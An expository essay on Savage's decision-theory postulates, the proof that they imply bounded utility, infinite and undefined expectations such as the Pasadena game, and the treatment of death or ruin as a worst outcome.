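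*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates P2 with a horse race. One bet pays 100 dollars if horse A wins, and another pays 100 dollars if horse B wins. If we change both bets so that they also pay 100 dollars if horse C wins, P2 requires the agent to rank them as before. Savage's own example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, and therefore decides to buy. As Pawitan and Lee point out, this example fits a dominance principle better than P2, because the businessman compares two options and P2 concerns four. But his conclusion does follow from P1 and P2 together, for any finite number of cases.

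P6 corresponds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers one ducat to nothing, and let x be the loss of a million ducats. P6 requires that the states can be divided into pieces such that the agent still prefers the ducat when x replaces it in any one piece. Dividing them by the results of thirty coin tosses might be enough, since each piece would have a chance of about one in a billion. P6 therefore rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad. With P5, it also requires infinitely many states, since no finite set could be divided finely enough.

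### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

Savage inferred probabilities from bets. If y is better than x, and the agent prefers yBx to yAx, then B is more probable than A for that agent. P5 guarantees that such a pair of outcomes exists, and P4 guarantees that the comparison is the same for every such pair. P2 ensures that adding C to both A and B leaves the comparison unchanged if neither overlaps with C.

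These comparisons rank events by probability but don't assign them numbers. To get numbers, Fishburn's version of the proof uses P6 to show that we can split any non-null event into two equally probable halves, and so divide the set of states into 2^n equally probable cells. We can then estimate an event's probability by comparing the event with unions of cells. With 1,024 cells, an event at least as probable as the union of any 307 cells but less probable than the union of any 308 has a probability between 0.2998 and 0.3008. The width of this interval shrinks to zero as n grows.

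The result is a unique probability P for every set of states. It is finitely additive, so the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. For infinitely many events this can fail. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, note that it has to fail somewhere when every set of states counts as an event, as it does for Savage. Each single state has probability zero, and any event B contains, for every p between 0 and 1, a smaller event with probability p·P(B). (Fishburn adds that there must be uncountably many states, but one of his own exercises, described below, uses the whole numbers as states.)

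Simple acts now behave like simple lotteries. Swapping two outcomes between equally probable events makes no difference to the agent, and a finite series of swaps turns any simple act into any other that gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two. And since events come in every probability, every simple lottery matches some act. It remains to check von Neumann and Morgenstern's three axioms. P1 gives ordering, while independence rests mainly on P2 and continuity on P6. Their theorem then provides a utility function u such that the agent ranks simple acts by

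P(A₁)u(x₁) + P(A₂)u(x₂) + … + P(A_k)u(x_k),

where the act gives x₁ on A₁, x₂ on A₂, and so on. Savage reused their proof, "expressed, as the teacher used to say, in my own words".

This derivation does not bound u. An agent can rank simple acts by their average payout in ducats, as with simple lotteries, and utility then has no upper bound.

### What P7 adds

Savage considered the argument that the theorem for simple acts is enough because outcomes can be treated as finite in number. A human life, for example, has only finitely many possible lengths if we measure it to the nearest microsecond and ignore the possibility of living a thousand years. He replied that infinite sets often make a theory simpler. Geometry would be very hard to study if space had only finitely many points, and economists treat annual income as a continuous variable although it is always a whole number of cents. This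 argument from convenience does not show that a rational agent must have preferences among acts with infinitely many outcomes, and the bound on utility comes from those acts.

Savage could simply have postulated that the agent also ranks acts with infinitely many possible outcomes by expected utility. He saw no serious objection to that, but he wanted his postulates to be standards of consistency among decisions. HePostulated P7 instead, which he thought was in the spirit of the sure-thing principle. P7 compares one act, f, as a whole with the individual outcomes of another act, g. If the agent would not give up any outcome of g to have f instead, then the agent does not prefer f to g.

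Fishburn's P7 is slightly weaker, because it applies only if the agent strictly prefers every g(s) to f, or f to every g(s). Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, shows that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6. Suppose that f ≾ g(s) for every s, but g ≺ f. We can use P6 to make f slightly worse and get an act f′ that is still better than g. Every g(s) is now strictly better than f′, but the agent prefers f′ to g, which violates Fishburn's version as well.

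Savage gave an example in which P1 to P6 hold and P7 fails, and Fishburn turned it into a textbook exercise. The states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and probability is finitely additive. Every single number has probability 0, the even numbers together have probability 1/2, the multiples of three have probability 1/3, and so on. The outcomes are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, with u(x) = x. The agent values an act f at

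W(f) = E(f) + lim P{f(s) ≥ 1 − ε} as ε shrinks to zero.

The first term is the expected utility of f. The second is a bonus for the probability of getting arbitrarily close to the missing top outcome. A simple act gets no bonus, because the utility of its best outcome is a fixed amount below 1. So the agent ranks simple acts by expected utility.

Let f give 0 in every odd-numbered state and n/(n + 1) in every even-numbered state n. For any ε > 0, all but finitely many even-numbered states give at least 1 − ε, and any finite set of states has probability 0. Both terms are therefore 1/2 and W(f) = 1, so the agent prefers f to every outcome. Let g be the same as f, except that it gives 1/2 instead of 0 in the odd-numbered states. By P7, the agent should not prefer g to f, because f is better than every outcome of g. But W(g) = 5/4, so the agent does prefer g to f.

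Fishburn uses the same example to test a weaker P7, which compares the outcomes of g only with a constant act, one that gives the same outcome x in every state. If everything g can give is better than x, then g must be at least as good as x, and if everything g can give is worse, g must be no better than x. The agent in the example satisfies this condition. If everything g can give is worse than x, for instance, g stays a fixed distance below 1, so it gets no bonus and its expected utility cannot be above x. So the weaker condition does not guarantee that an agent maximises expected utility, at least when probability is only finitely additive. Savage suspected that a theory built on countable additivity from the start would need little or nothing like P7.

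A condition of this weaker kind was enough in the earlier proof about countable mixtures, but that proof applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to infinite lotteries, which gave each lottery a real value. P6 is less powerful because it only concerns inserting a fixed outcome into an act.

Even the full P7 is a weak form of dominance. If we add the outcome 1 to Savage's example and remove the bonus, so that the agent maximises expected utility, all seven postulates hold. An act that gives n/(n + 1) in every state n has an expected utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent between it and getting 1 for sure, although 1 is better in every state.

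P7 makes P3 superfluous. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates, and Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*, add that P5 and P6 aren't needed to show it. Half of P3 is immediate. If x ≾ y, then every outcome of yAx is at least as good as x, so by P7 yAx is at least as good as x. For the other half, suppose that x ≺ y but the agent is indifferent between x and yAx. By P4 the same holds for every other pair of outcomes, so all outcomes are equally good given A. By P7 all acts are then equally good given A, which means that A is null, the one case that P3 exempts. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) show that P3 is the only redundant postulate, so P7 doesn't follow from the others.

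### The proof that utility is bounded

This result is Fishburn's Theorem 14.5, and he describes his proof as essentially Savage's. The proof starts by supposing that P1 to P7 hold and that u is unbounded above.

We can divide the states into two equally probable events and call one of them B₁. We then divide the other event in the same way, call one half B₂, and continue. This gives an infinite sequence of disjoint events B₁, B₂, B₃, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. The states in none of these events form an event whose probability is below every 2^−n and is therefore 0, so we can add them to B₁. Since u is unbounded above, we can choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each better than the one before, such that u(x_n) is at least 2^n. Let f be the function that gives x_n on B_n. Every function from states to outcomes is an act, so f is an act. If utility is linear in money, f could pay 2 ducats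 on B₁, 4 on B₂, 8 on B₃, and so on.

We now show that the agent prefers f to every outcome. For any whole number N, let f_N be the truncation of f that agrees with f on B₁, …, B_N and gives x_N in all the remaining states. This is a simple act, so its value is its expected utility, which is

2^−1 u(x₁) + 2^−2 u(x₂) + … + 2^−N u(x_N) + 2^−N u(x_N) ≥ N + 1.

In the remaining states, f gives something better than x_N. By P7, f is at least as good as x_N given those states, and since f and f_N agree everywhere else, f is at least as good as f_N overall. For any outcome x, we can choose an N larger than u(x). The agent then prefers f_N to x, and so also prefers f to x. For example, truncating f after B₁₀₀₀ leaves a simple act worth 1,001 ducats, so f is better than a thousand ducats.

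Next, we improve f by changing only its outcome on B₁, from x₁ to x₂, and call the result g. The same argument shows that the agent prefers g to every outcome. Since f is better than every outcome, it is better than each g(s), so g ≾ f by P7. Likewise, g is better than each f(s), so f ≾ g. The agent is therefore indifferent between f and g.

But x₂ is better than x₁, and B₁ has probability 1/2, so by P3 the agent prefers g to f given B₁. The two acts agree in all other states, so by P2 the agent prefers g to f overall. This contradicts the agent's indifference between f and g, so u must be bounded above.

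A symmetric argument shows that u is bounded below. If it were not, we could choose outcomes with utilities of at most −2, −4, −8 and so on, and build from them an act that is worse than every outcome. Making that act still worse on B₁ leads to the same contradiction.

The clash arises because P7 implies that any two acts that are better than every outcome are equally good, while P2 and P3 require the agent to care about an improvement on an event of positive probability. Suppose two dealers sell tickets for the same St Petersburg game, one for one ducat and the other for two. The cheaper ticket leaves the buyer one ducat richer in every state. But if the buyer's utility is linear, each ticket is better than any sum the other could leave them with, so P7 implies that the buyer is indifferent between the tickets.

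No such clash arises when utility is bounded. An act that is better than every outcome must then have, with probability one, a utility as close to the upper bound as we like. We therefore cannot noticeably improve it on any event of positive probability, so all such acts can be equally good. In Savage's example with the outcomes below 1, an agent who maximised expected utility would value each such act at exactly 1.

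Savage introduced P7 to extend expected utility to acts with infinitely many outcomes, and it does so once utility is bounded. Rescale u to run from 0 to 1, and cut that range into n equal slices. Replacing the utility of each of an act's outcomes with the bottom of its slice gives a lower estimate of the act's value, and replacing it with the top gives an upper estimate. P7 ensures that the act's true value lies between these estimates, up to an error as small as we like. The act's expected utility also lies between them, and they differ by at most 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, the value and the expected utility must be equal, so the agent ranks all acts by expected utility.

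### What the proof uses

The same argument works for any infinite sequence of disjoint events B_n with positive probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …. We can choose outcomes such that u(x_n) is at least 1/p_n, and each event again adds at least 1 to the expected utility of the truncated acts. But there must be infinitely many such events. If the only uncertainty were where a roulette ball will land, every act would be simple, and linear utility would be consistent with every postulate except P6, which requires ever finer partitions.

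The proof also needs f and g to be among the acts that the agent ranks. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, attributes the bound to the assumptions that there is an infinite partition into non-null events and that every function from states to outcomes is an act. Without the second assumption, utility can be unbounded. In one of Abdellaoui and Wakker's examples, all acts are simple, the outcomes are the rational numbers, and u(x) = x. The example satisfies P1 to P5 and the two conditions they use in place of P6, but its utility is unbounded in both directions.

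Nobody could offer f for sale, but the proof only requires the agent to have a preference about it. Savage's theory requires preferences about many acts that nobody will ever face. That requirement is open to criticism. Cassese considers it hardly plausible, as a matter of behaviour, that anyone has preferences over every function on an infinite set of states. Robert Aumann, whom Cassese quotes, had already called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

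The proof relies on completeness when it uses f_N ≾ f. For Savage and Fishburn, f_N ≾ f means only that the agent does not prefer f_N to f. If the ranking is complete, it follows that f is at least as good as f_N, and hence better than anything worse than f_N. This need not follow if the agent cannot compare f with f_N. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) says that others had attributed the bound mainly to P6 and P7, but that it actually comes from requiring a complete ranking of all acts.

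Letting the agent be undecided between some acts does not by itself avoid the contradiction, however. Suppose we take "at least as good as" as the basic relation, allow gaps in it, and keep P7 for all acts. P7 then implies that f is at least as good as both f_N and g, while P2 and P3 still imply that g is better than f. Acts like f and g must therefore be exempt from P7 as well as from completeness.

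The proof never applies P6 to f or g, so it is harder to reject than the argument from countable mixtures, which someone could avoid by treating the infinite lottery L as infinitely good and giving up continuity for such lotteries. A similar response doesn't help in Savage's theory. Treating f and g as infinitely good and therefore equal satisfies P7 but violates P2, as Savage shows with another example, whose outcomes are the non-negative numbers. Ranking g above f instead would satisfy P2, but at the expense of P7. P7 plays much the same role here as Countable Independence does in the earlier setting, since both rule out an act or lottery that is better than everything it could yield.

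Someone who wants utility to be unbounded, the ranking to be complete and every function from states to outcomes to count as an act therefore has to give up either P2 or P7. Giving up P2 looks worse, since it means being indifferent to an improvement that has an even chance of mattering. The argument for P7 is that the agent would rather have had f whatever g turns out to give, and so seems to have no reason to choose g. But if utility is unbounded, this is also true of f compared with itself, because the agent prefers f to every outcome that f could give. So a defender of unbounded utility can reply that preferring f to every outcome of g is no evidence about which act is better. Anyone who gives this reply has to restrict reasoning by cases, the kind of reasoning that made the businessman's decision look so obviously right.

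### How the result came to light

In 1954, Savage believed that his postulates left open whether utility is bounded. He stated the final theorem only for bounded acts, those whose utility stays between two numbers with probability one. If utility had no upper bound, he wrote, one could easily construct acts of infinite utility even with all seven postulates. He didn't investigate whether preferences among unbounded acts also follow expected utility, because he didn't think the question was interesting enough.

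Fishburn recalls that he and Savage discovered the mistake some years later, while working on a related theory. Fishburn published the theorem and its proof in 1970. In the 1972 edition of his book, Savage added a footnote saying that he and Fishburn had discovered, "to my surprise", that the postulates imply bounded utility. He conceded that this puts the book's next several paragraphs "in a new light". The discovery also showed that his theorem was stronger than he had thought. If utility is bounded then every act is bounded, so he had proved the result for all acts.

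The economist Kenneth Arrow found that a similar set of axioms also implies bounded utility, a result Wakker dates to a 1971 book. Arrow's lectures were published in Helsinki in 1965, and Arrow (1966), *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty*, revised the first of them. His system is countably additive and replaces P6 with an axiom called monotone continuity. This axiom concerns a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no state common to all of them. If the agent prefers g to f, then replacing the outcomes of g with any fixed outcome on a late enough event in the sequence must leave that preference unchanged.

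With this axiom, we can derive the contradiction without the full P7. Let f and g be the acts from the proof, with g better than f, and let the events in the sequence be the complement of B₁, the complement of B₁ ∪ B₂, and so on. By monotone continuity, we can replace g's outcomes on some event in this sequence with a fixed outcome, say x₁, and the agent will still prefer the resulting act to f. That act is simple, so if utility is unbounded above, some outcome is better than it and therefore better than f. This contradicts the earlier result that f is better than every outcome. We still need dominance to prove that result, but the weaker version, which compares acts only with constant ones, is enough.

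Savage originally declined to assume a bound on utility mainly because of a common practice in statistics. His own feeling was that, "theological questions aside", no act has infinite utility, and he thought one might reasonably make this a postulate. But statisticians often set the penalty for a wrong estimate in proportion to the square of the error, which has no upper limit if the unknown quantity has none. Savage admitted that such a penalty is never really reasonable for very large errors, but he thought those errors were so improbable that the simplification did almost no harm. If the theory included a bound, every calculation of this kind would contradict it, so he proposed to leave the bound out and handle problems with unbounded utility cautiously. Since his postulates imply the bound anyway, within his theory an unlimited squared-error penalty can only approximate a utility function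 that levels off when errors become large enough.

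## What changes when one outcome is the worst

Savage's postulates imply that utility has a lower limit, but they leave open whether any outcome reaches it. For example, an agent whose utility for wealth w is w/(1 + w) can satisfy all seven postulates whether or not the possible outcomes include zero wealth, which would be the worst.

The reverse inference, from a worst outcome to a lower limit, needs much less than seven postulates, but it does need a real-valued utility function. Let u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 1, and suppose the worst outcome z is so bad that the agent would rather have x for sure than y with any chance at all of z instead. If that chance is one in a million, u(z) must be below −999,999. If it is one in a billion, u(z) must be below −999,999,999. No real number is low enough for every chance, so this agent has a worst outcome but no real-valued utility function. Such an agent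 violates P6 in Savage's theory and the continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. (Some people claim to think of death or ruin this way, which raises problems of its own.)

Savage's seven postulates together impose an upper limit on utility whether or not there is a worst outcome, and a worst outcome does not impose one by itself. Fishburn proves the upper and lower limits separately. His argument for the upper limit uses only a series of better and better prizes, so the worst outcome appears in neither of the two acts that produce the contradiction. Given all seven postulates, assuming a worst outcome adds only that some outcome has utility exactly at the lower limit. The assumption starts to matter for bounds when we give up one of the postulates.

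### Savage's example with a floor and no ceiling

Savage described the following example in correspondence with Fishburn, who set it as an exercise. The states are the numbers from 0 to 1. The probability of an interval is its length, and this probability extends to every other set of states, as Savage's theory requires. The outcomes are all the non-negative numbers, with u(x) = x, so 0 is the worst outcome and utility has no upper bound. The agent ranks all acts by expected utility, which may be infinite, and is indifferent between any two acts whose expected utility is infinite.

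This agent can rank every act. If we replace all outcomes of an act f above some number c with c, the truncated act has a utility between 0 and c, so its expectation is finite. As we raise c, this expectation never falls, so it either approaches a finite number or grows without limit. In both cases f has a value. The argument only requires utility to have a floor. If we delete 0 from the set of outcomes, no outcome is the worst, but the agent can still rank every act in the same way.

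Fishburn asks the reader to verify that P1 and P3 to P7 hold. P1 holds because the non-negative numbers together with infinity form a complete ordering. P4 and P5 concern only simple acts, which have ordinary expectations. P6 is less obvious. It rules out infinitely good outcomes, but here only acts can be infinitely good. Suppose f has an expected utility of 3 and g an infinite one. We can truncate g at some c high enough for the truncated act to be worth more than 4, and divide the states into pieces with probabilities below 1/c. If we replace g's outcomes in any one piece with a fixed outcome, the truncated act loses less than 1, so the modified g is still better than f.

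P3 and P7 use preferences "given A", which without P2 may depend on what happens outside A. Both postulates hold if we read "f ≾ g given A" as a claim about every way of filling in the outcomes outside A. For P7, suppose that given A the agent finds f at least as good as each outcome g can yield there. Then f's contribution to expected utility on A is at least the probability of A times the utility of any of those outcomes, so it is at least as large as g's.

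P2 fails. Let A be the states below 1/2, and let h be a tail that pays 4 on the next quarter of the states, 8 on the next eighth, 16 on the next sixteenth, and so on. Each piece adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Now consider four acts:

| Act | Outcome in A | Outcome elsewhere | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | h | infinite |
| g | 0 | h | infinite |
| f′ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
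| g′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers f′ to g′ but is indifferent between f and g. This violates P2, because f differs from g exactly as f′ differs from g′, and P2 requires the agent to ignore the states in which the two acts being compared agree.

This problem is worse than occasionally failing to notice half a ducat. Even if the whole tail occupied only a billionth of the states, its expected utility would still be infinite. An agent who thinks that every available option carries some small chance of such a tail is therefore indifferent among all of them. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) describes the corresponding problem in the theory of lotteries, where it violates independence. One of its gambles is a coin flip that yields infinite utility on heads and 10,000 on tails. The expectation would still be infinite if tails yielded nothing, so an agent who goes by expectations has no reason to want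 the 10,000.

One way to break such ties is to use a finer set of infinite values. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Adding a half to an infinite hyperreal number gives a larger one, so the value of f exceeds that of g by exactly 1/2. The method gives precise infinite values to many gambles whose expectations diverge to plus or minus infinity, but it violates the continuity axiom. In Savage's theory it would also violate P7, which requires indifference between any two acts that are better than every outcome.

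### The Pasadena game

If utility has neither a floor nor a ceiling, some acts have no expected utility at all, not even an infinite one. The standard illustration comes from Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004). In their Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is

(−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n,

which we can take to be in units of utility. The player gains 2 with probability 1/2, loses 2 with probability 1/4, gains 8/3 with probability 1/8, loses 4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

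1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added up in this order, the series comes to log 2, or about 0.69. But the gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and the losses alone add up to minus infinity. The sum of such a series depends on the order of its terms. If we count one gain and then two losses each time, we get

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …,

which comes to about 0.35. With one gain for every four losses the sum is 0, and with two gains for every loss it is about 1.04. In general, p gains for every q losses give log 2 + (1/2)log(p/q). Varying the proportions along the way can produce any sum we like, including plus and minus infinity.

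In Savage's theory, an act is only a function from states to outcomes, and the states have no order. The natural order of the tosses is therefore no reason to add up the payoffs in that order. A wheel of fortune could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and its sectors could be arranged in any order.

Because utility had a floor in Savage's example, we had only one cap to raise when truncating, and the expectation could only go up. In the Pasadena game we need a cap on gains and another on losses, and the result depends on how fast we raise one relative to the other. If the cap on losses always admits four times as many tosses as the cap on gains, the expectation tends to 0. If the two caps admit equally many, it tends to log 2. Assuming a worst outcome rules out the game because its losses are unlimited, and assuming a best outcome rules it out because its gains are. Under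 either assumption, every act has an expected utility, finite or infinite. Wakker regards undefined expectations as a harder problem than infinite ones. He mentions Toulet's 1986 attempt to extend preferences to acts with infinite expectations, which left open what to do when utility is unbounded in both directions.

Suppose someone has to choose between the Pasadena game and a sure 100. According to *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a theory that ranks options by their expectations permits either choice, because the game's expectation is undefined and cannot be compared with 100. A theory based on stochastic dominance also permits either choice. It rejects an option only if some alternative gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. That verdict seems tolerable. It is much harder to accept that the first theory cannot rank the Altadena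 game above the Pasadena game. Altadena pays one unit more in every state, and so stochastically dominates Pasadena, but both expectations are undefined.

Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report Terrence Fine's result that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with the standard axioms, even values that put Pasadena above the other two. The earlier argument about countable mixtures makes this less surprising, because it showed that the utilities of a lottery's outcomes need not determine its value if there are infinitely many of them. Dominance excludes many of these valuations. It puts Altadena above Pasadena, and it rules out any finite value for the St Petersburg game if utility is linear and the agent also has to value the game's tails. But it doesn't determine the value of the Pasadena game. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006),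 Hájek and Nover suggest that additional preference axioms might do so.

In 2008 Kenny Easwaran proposed that the average payoff over many plays of the Pasadena game could give the value of a single play. The average converges in probability to log 2, meaning that after enough plays it is very likely to be close to that number, which Easwaran called the game's weak expectation. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that for a modified version of the game the weak expectation may be a very poor guide to one play. Jan Sprenger and Remco Heesen also reject it as a guide in a 2011 paper, and recommend bounded utility instead. With bounded utility the gains and losses both have finite sums, so the order in which they are added makes no difference. A floor alone would prevent undefined expectations but still allow infinite ones.

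Even that overstates what a worst outcome achieves, because it gives a complete ranking only if all acts with infinite expected utility tie. Wakker mentions a criterion from the theory of economic growth that can break some of these ties. It compares two options by the total of their differences instead of by the difference between their totals. In Savage's example, f yields 1 more than g in half of the states and the same in the rest, so f is better by 1/2. But suppose one act yields the gains of the Pasadena game and otherwise 0, and another yields the size of the losses and otherwise 0. Neither act ever yields less than 0, so both are available in Savage's example. Both have infinite expected utility, and the difference between them is the Pasadena game, which has no well-defined expected utility. So if we break ties by comparing differences, some pairs of acts have no ranking, with or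 without a worst outcome.

### Acts better or worse than every outcome

Fishburn calls an act big if the agent prefers it to every outcome, and little if the agent prefers every outcome to it. All other acts are normal. In Savage's example, the acts with infinite expected utility are big, and no act is little.

If all seven postulates hold, utility is bounded, but big and little acts can still exist. Let the upper and lower limits of utility be 1 and 0. A big act's utility must be as close to 1 as we like with probability one, and Fishburn shows that such an act can exist only if no outcome has a utility of exactly 1. Likewise, a little act can exist only if no outcome has a utility of exactly 0, so a worst outcome rules out little acts. This also follows more directly from P7. If z is the worst outcome, everything an act can yield is at least as good as z, so by P7 the act is too.

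An act can be worse than every outcome it could yield, because Savage's probabilities need only be finitely additive. Let the states be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, each with probability 0, as in the example Savage used to show that P7 is independent of the first six postulates. Let the outcomes be the numbers greater than 0 and at most 1, with u(x) = x, and let the act yield 1/n in state n. Only 999 states yield more than a thousandth, and together they have probability 0. Likewise, for any other threshold above 0, the states that yield more are finite in number and together have probability 0. The act therefore has an expected utility of 0, so the agent prefers any of the outcomes for sure, even a millionth, to the act.

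If 0 is added to the outcomes, it becomes the worst one, and the act is no longer little because the agent is indifferent between the act and 0. This indifference is still odd, since the act is better than 0 in every state.

Countable additivity would rule out such an act. The probability that the act yields more than 1/2 is 0, and so is the probability that it yields more than 1/3, more than 1/4, and so on. Each of these events contains the one before, and together they include every state. If probability were countably additive, the probability of all the states together would be 0, but it must be 1. The same reasoning applies to big acts. With bounded utility and countably additive probability, there are no big or little acts, whether or not there is a best or a worst outcome.

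Finite additivity also affects how we calculate expectations. Fishburn points out that when we approximate an act by other acts, they must approach it uniformly, which means getting close to it in all states at once. For example, the act that yields n/(n + 1) in state n has an expected utility of 1, and rounding its utility down to the nearest hundredth gives an act with an expected utility of 0.99. Acts that match the original in the first N states and yield 0 from then on agree with it in any given state once N is large enough, but each has an expected utility of 0 because the first N states have probability 0.

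### Best and worst prizes as a measuring scale

If an agent has both a best and a worst outcome, every act is normal. Fishburn proves that any act ranked between two simple lotteries is exactly as good as one particular mixture of them. So every act is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst outcome otherwise. We can use that probability as the act's value.

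Decision analysts use this idea to measure utilities in a procedure called the standard gamble. The lecture notes *The Axioms of Rational Behavior* make it an axiom that, for each outcome C, the decision maker can name a probability π(C) that makes them indifferent between C for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability π(C) and the worst otherwise. Another axiom is that, of two such lotteries, the decision maker prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

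Suppose the worst prize is nothing, the best is 1,000 ducats, and the agent is indifferent between 300 ducats and an even chance of 1,000. Then π(300) = 0.5. What is a gamble worth that gives 1,000 ducats with probability 0.1, 300 with probability 0.4, and nothing otherwise? We replace the 300 ducats with the lottery that is equally good, which requires the independence axiom. The agent now has a total chance of

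0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3

of winning 1,000 ducats. If π(150) is 0.28, the agent will prefer the gamble to 150 ducats for sure. The same replacement works for any simple lottery and gives p₁π(x₁) + … + p_kπ(x_k), so π is a utility function and its expectation is the overall chance of the best prize.

Utility measured this way is a probability, so it cannot go below 0 or above 1. The bound comes from the existence of the two extreme prizes and the assumption that a suitable π(C) exists for every C. It does not require an infinite lottery, a dominance condition or P7. An agent who refuses any chance of the worst prize, however small, violates the assumption about π(C). This agent prefers 300 ducats to the lottery whenever π(300) is below 1, but prefers the lottery when π(300) is 1, because it then gives 1,000 ducats for sure.

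If there is a worst outcome but no best one, the utility scale has a natural zero but no maximum. If we give some outcome y a utility of 1, the indifference probability still measures the utility of anything worse than y. An outcome better than y has a utility of 1/p, where p is the probability at which a gamble between that outcome and the worst one is as good as getting y for certain. There is no limit on how small p can be, so there is no limit on how large these utilities can be. Having a worst outcome only removes the need for a separate calculation for outcomes with negative utility.

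Several well-known axiom systems include both a best and a worst prize from the start. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) begins with a finite list of prizes, which automatically has a best and a worst member, and assumes that every other prize is equivalent to a lottery between those two. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann used a best and a worst prize to define subjective probabilities as well. Their method combines a horse race, whose probabilities the agent is not given, with a roulette wheel, whose probabilities are known (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, *About Subjective Probability*, 2023). A bet on a horse yields the best prize if that horse wins and the worst prize otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between this bet and a spin of the wheel that yields the best prize with probability 0.2 and the worst otherwise, the agent's probability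 that the horse will win is 0.2.

The two prizes don't need to be extreme. If the agent satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, a bet with prizes of ten and five ducats would also give 0.2. Bastianello and Vergopoulos, following Fishburn, state a version of the theorem that drops the best and worst prizes and assumes only that the agent prefers some act to another. Fishburn has another theorem for problems in which different states allow different outcomes. It requires two prizes that are available in every state, one better than the other, but neither has to be the best or the worst. When the number of horses is finite, these theorems allow unbounded utility.

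With infinitely many states, utility may have to be bounded even without any assumption about extreme prizes. Fishburn extends the horse-race theorem to this case and shows that utility must be bounded if the states can be divided into infinitely many events that all have positive probability. If the states cannot be divided this way, utility may be unbounded.

The proof that the agent maximises expected utility in this setting, which Fishburn leaves as an exercise, is shorter when there is a best and a worst prize. We can cut the range of utility into slices, as for Savage's acts, but here some mixture of the best and worst prizes has the utility at the bottom of each slice, and another has the utility at the top. Replacing each state's roulette lottery with the bottom mixture for its slice gives an act that is at least as bad as the original in every state, and using the top mixture gives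 one that is at least as good. Comparing acts state by state is then enough, without a condition like P7. Later exercises in the same chapter reach the result without a best or a worst prize, but they take more work.

So most of these systems include extreme prizes for convenience, and including them is not evidence that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. For example, the economist Ken Binmore's extension of Bayesian decision theory assumes that the set of outcomes contains a best one and a worst one, and that each action leads to a finite gamble. A finite gamble cannot be a St Petersburg or Pasadena game, and it would have a finite expectation even if utility were unbounded. The bound in his theory therefore comes entirely from the assumption that the two extreme outcomes exist.

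## Death, ruin and catastrophe as worst outcomes

A theorist can stipulate a best and a worst prize. In real life, the usual candidates for the worst outcome are death for an individual and the collapse of civilisation for a society. If such an outcome has a finite utility, an expected-utility maximiser will accept some small enough chance of it in return for a trivial gain. If its utility isn't finite, an agent who cares about it can't have a real-valued utility function.

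### A penny for a chance of death

Give the agent's present situation a utility of 0, the same situation with an extra penny a utility of 1, and death a utility of −D. Taking the penny together with a chance p of death has an expected utility of

(1 − p) − pD,

which is above zero whenever p is less than 1/(1 + D). However large D is, there is always such a p. This is just the Archimedean condition applied to three outcomes, and it doesn't require death to be the worst outcome of all.

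We can roughly estimate p from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, takes it to be roughly a hundred times consumption per head. For someone who spends 40,000 dollars a year, that comes to four million dollars, so a penny would compensate for a risk of death of about 1 in 400 million.

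The natural objection is that no sane person would risk their life for a penny. Fishburn mentions the usual reply, that people already take small risks of death in everyday life. Driving a mile or two to a cheaper shop probably carries more than a 1 in 400 million chance of death, and people do it to save a few dollars.

The reply isn't conclusive. Someone who drives to the shop may never have thought about the risk, so the trip may show carelessness rather than a considered preference. Staying at home also carries some risk, so the driver is choosing between two chances of death. But this second point counts more against the objector. If every option carries some chance of death, an agent who would never accept a higher chance for an ordinary gain must always pick the safest option. Money, music and friends would then matter only when the safest options were equally safe. It seems more likely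 that our intuition about the penny is unreliable, because we picture a noticeable risk when we try to imagine a chance of one in 400 million.

### Infinitely bad outcomes

If the agent still refuses every chance of death, however small, no real number is large enough for D. If we set the utility of death to −∞ instead, every option with a positive chance of death has an expected utility of −∞, so the agent is indifferent between a one in a billion chance of dying and an even chance. People who call death infinitely bad presumably prefer the smaller chance. To represent their preferences, we have to replace the single number with a lexicographic ranking, which compares probabilities of death first and considers everything else only when those are equal.

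### Consumption close to zero

Some utility functions that economists often use imply that ruin is infinitely bad, though economists seldom say so. Let c be consumption as a fraction of its present level. In the standard family that Hosoya considered, marginal utility is c^(−η), where η (written θ earlier) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Utility falls without limit as c approaches zero whenever η is at least 1, as it is for the logarithm (η = 1) and −1/c (η = 2).

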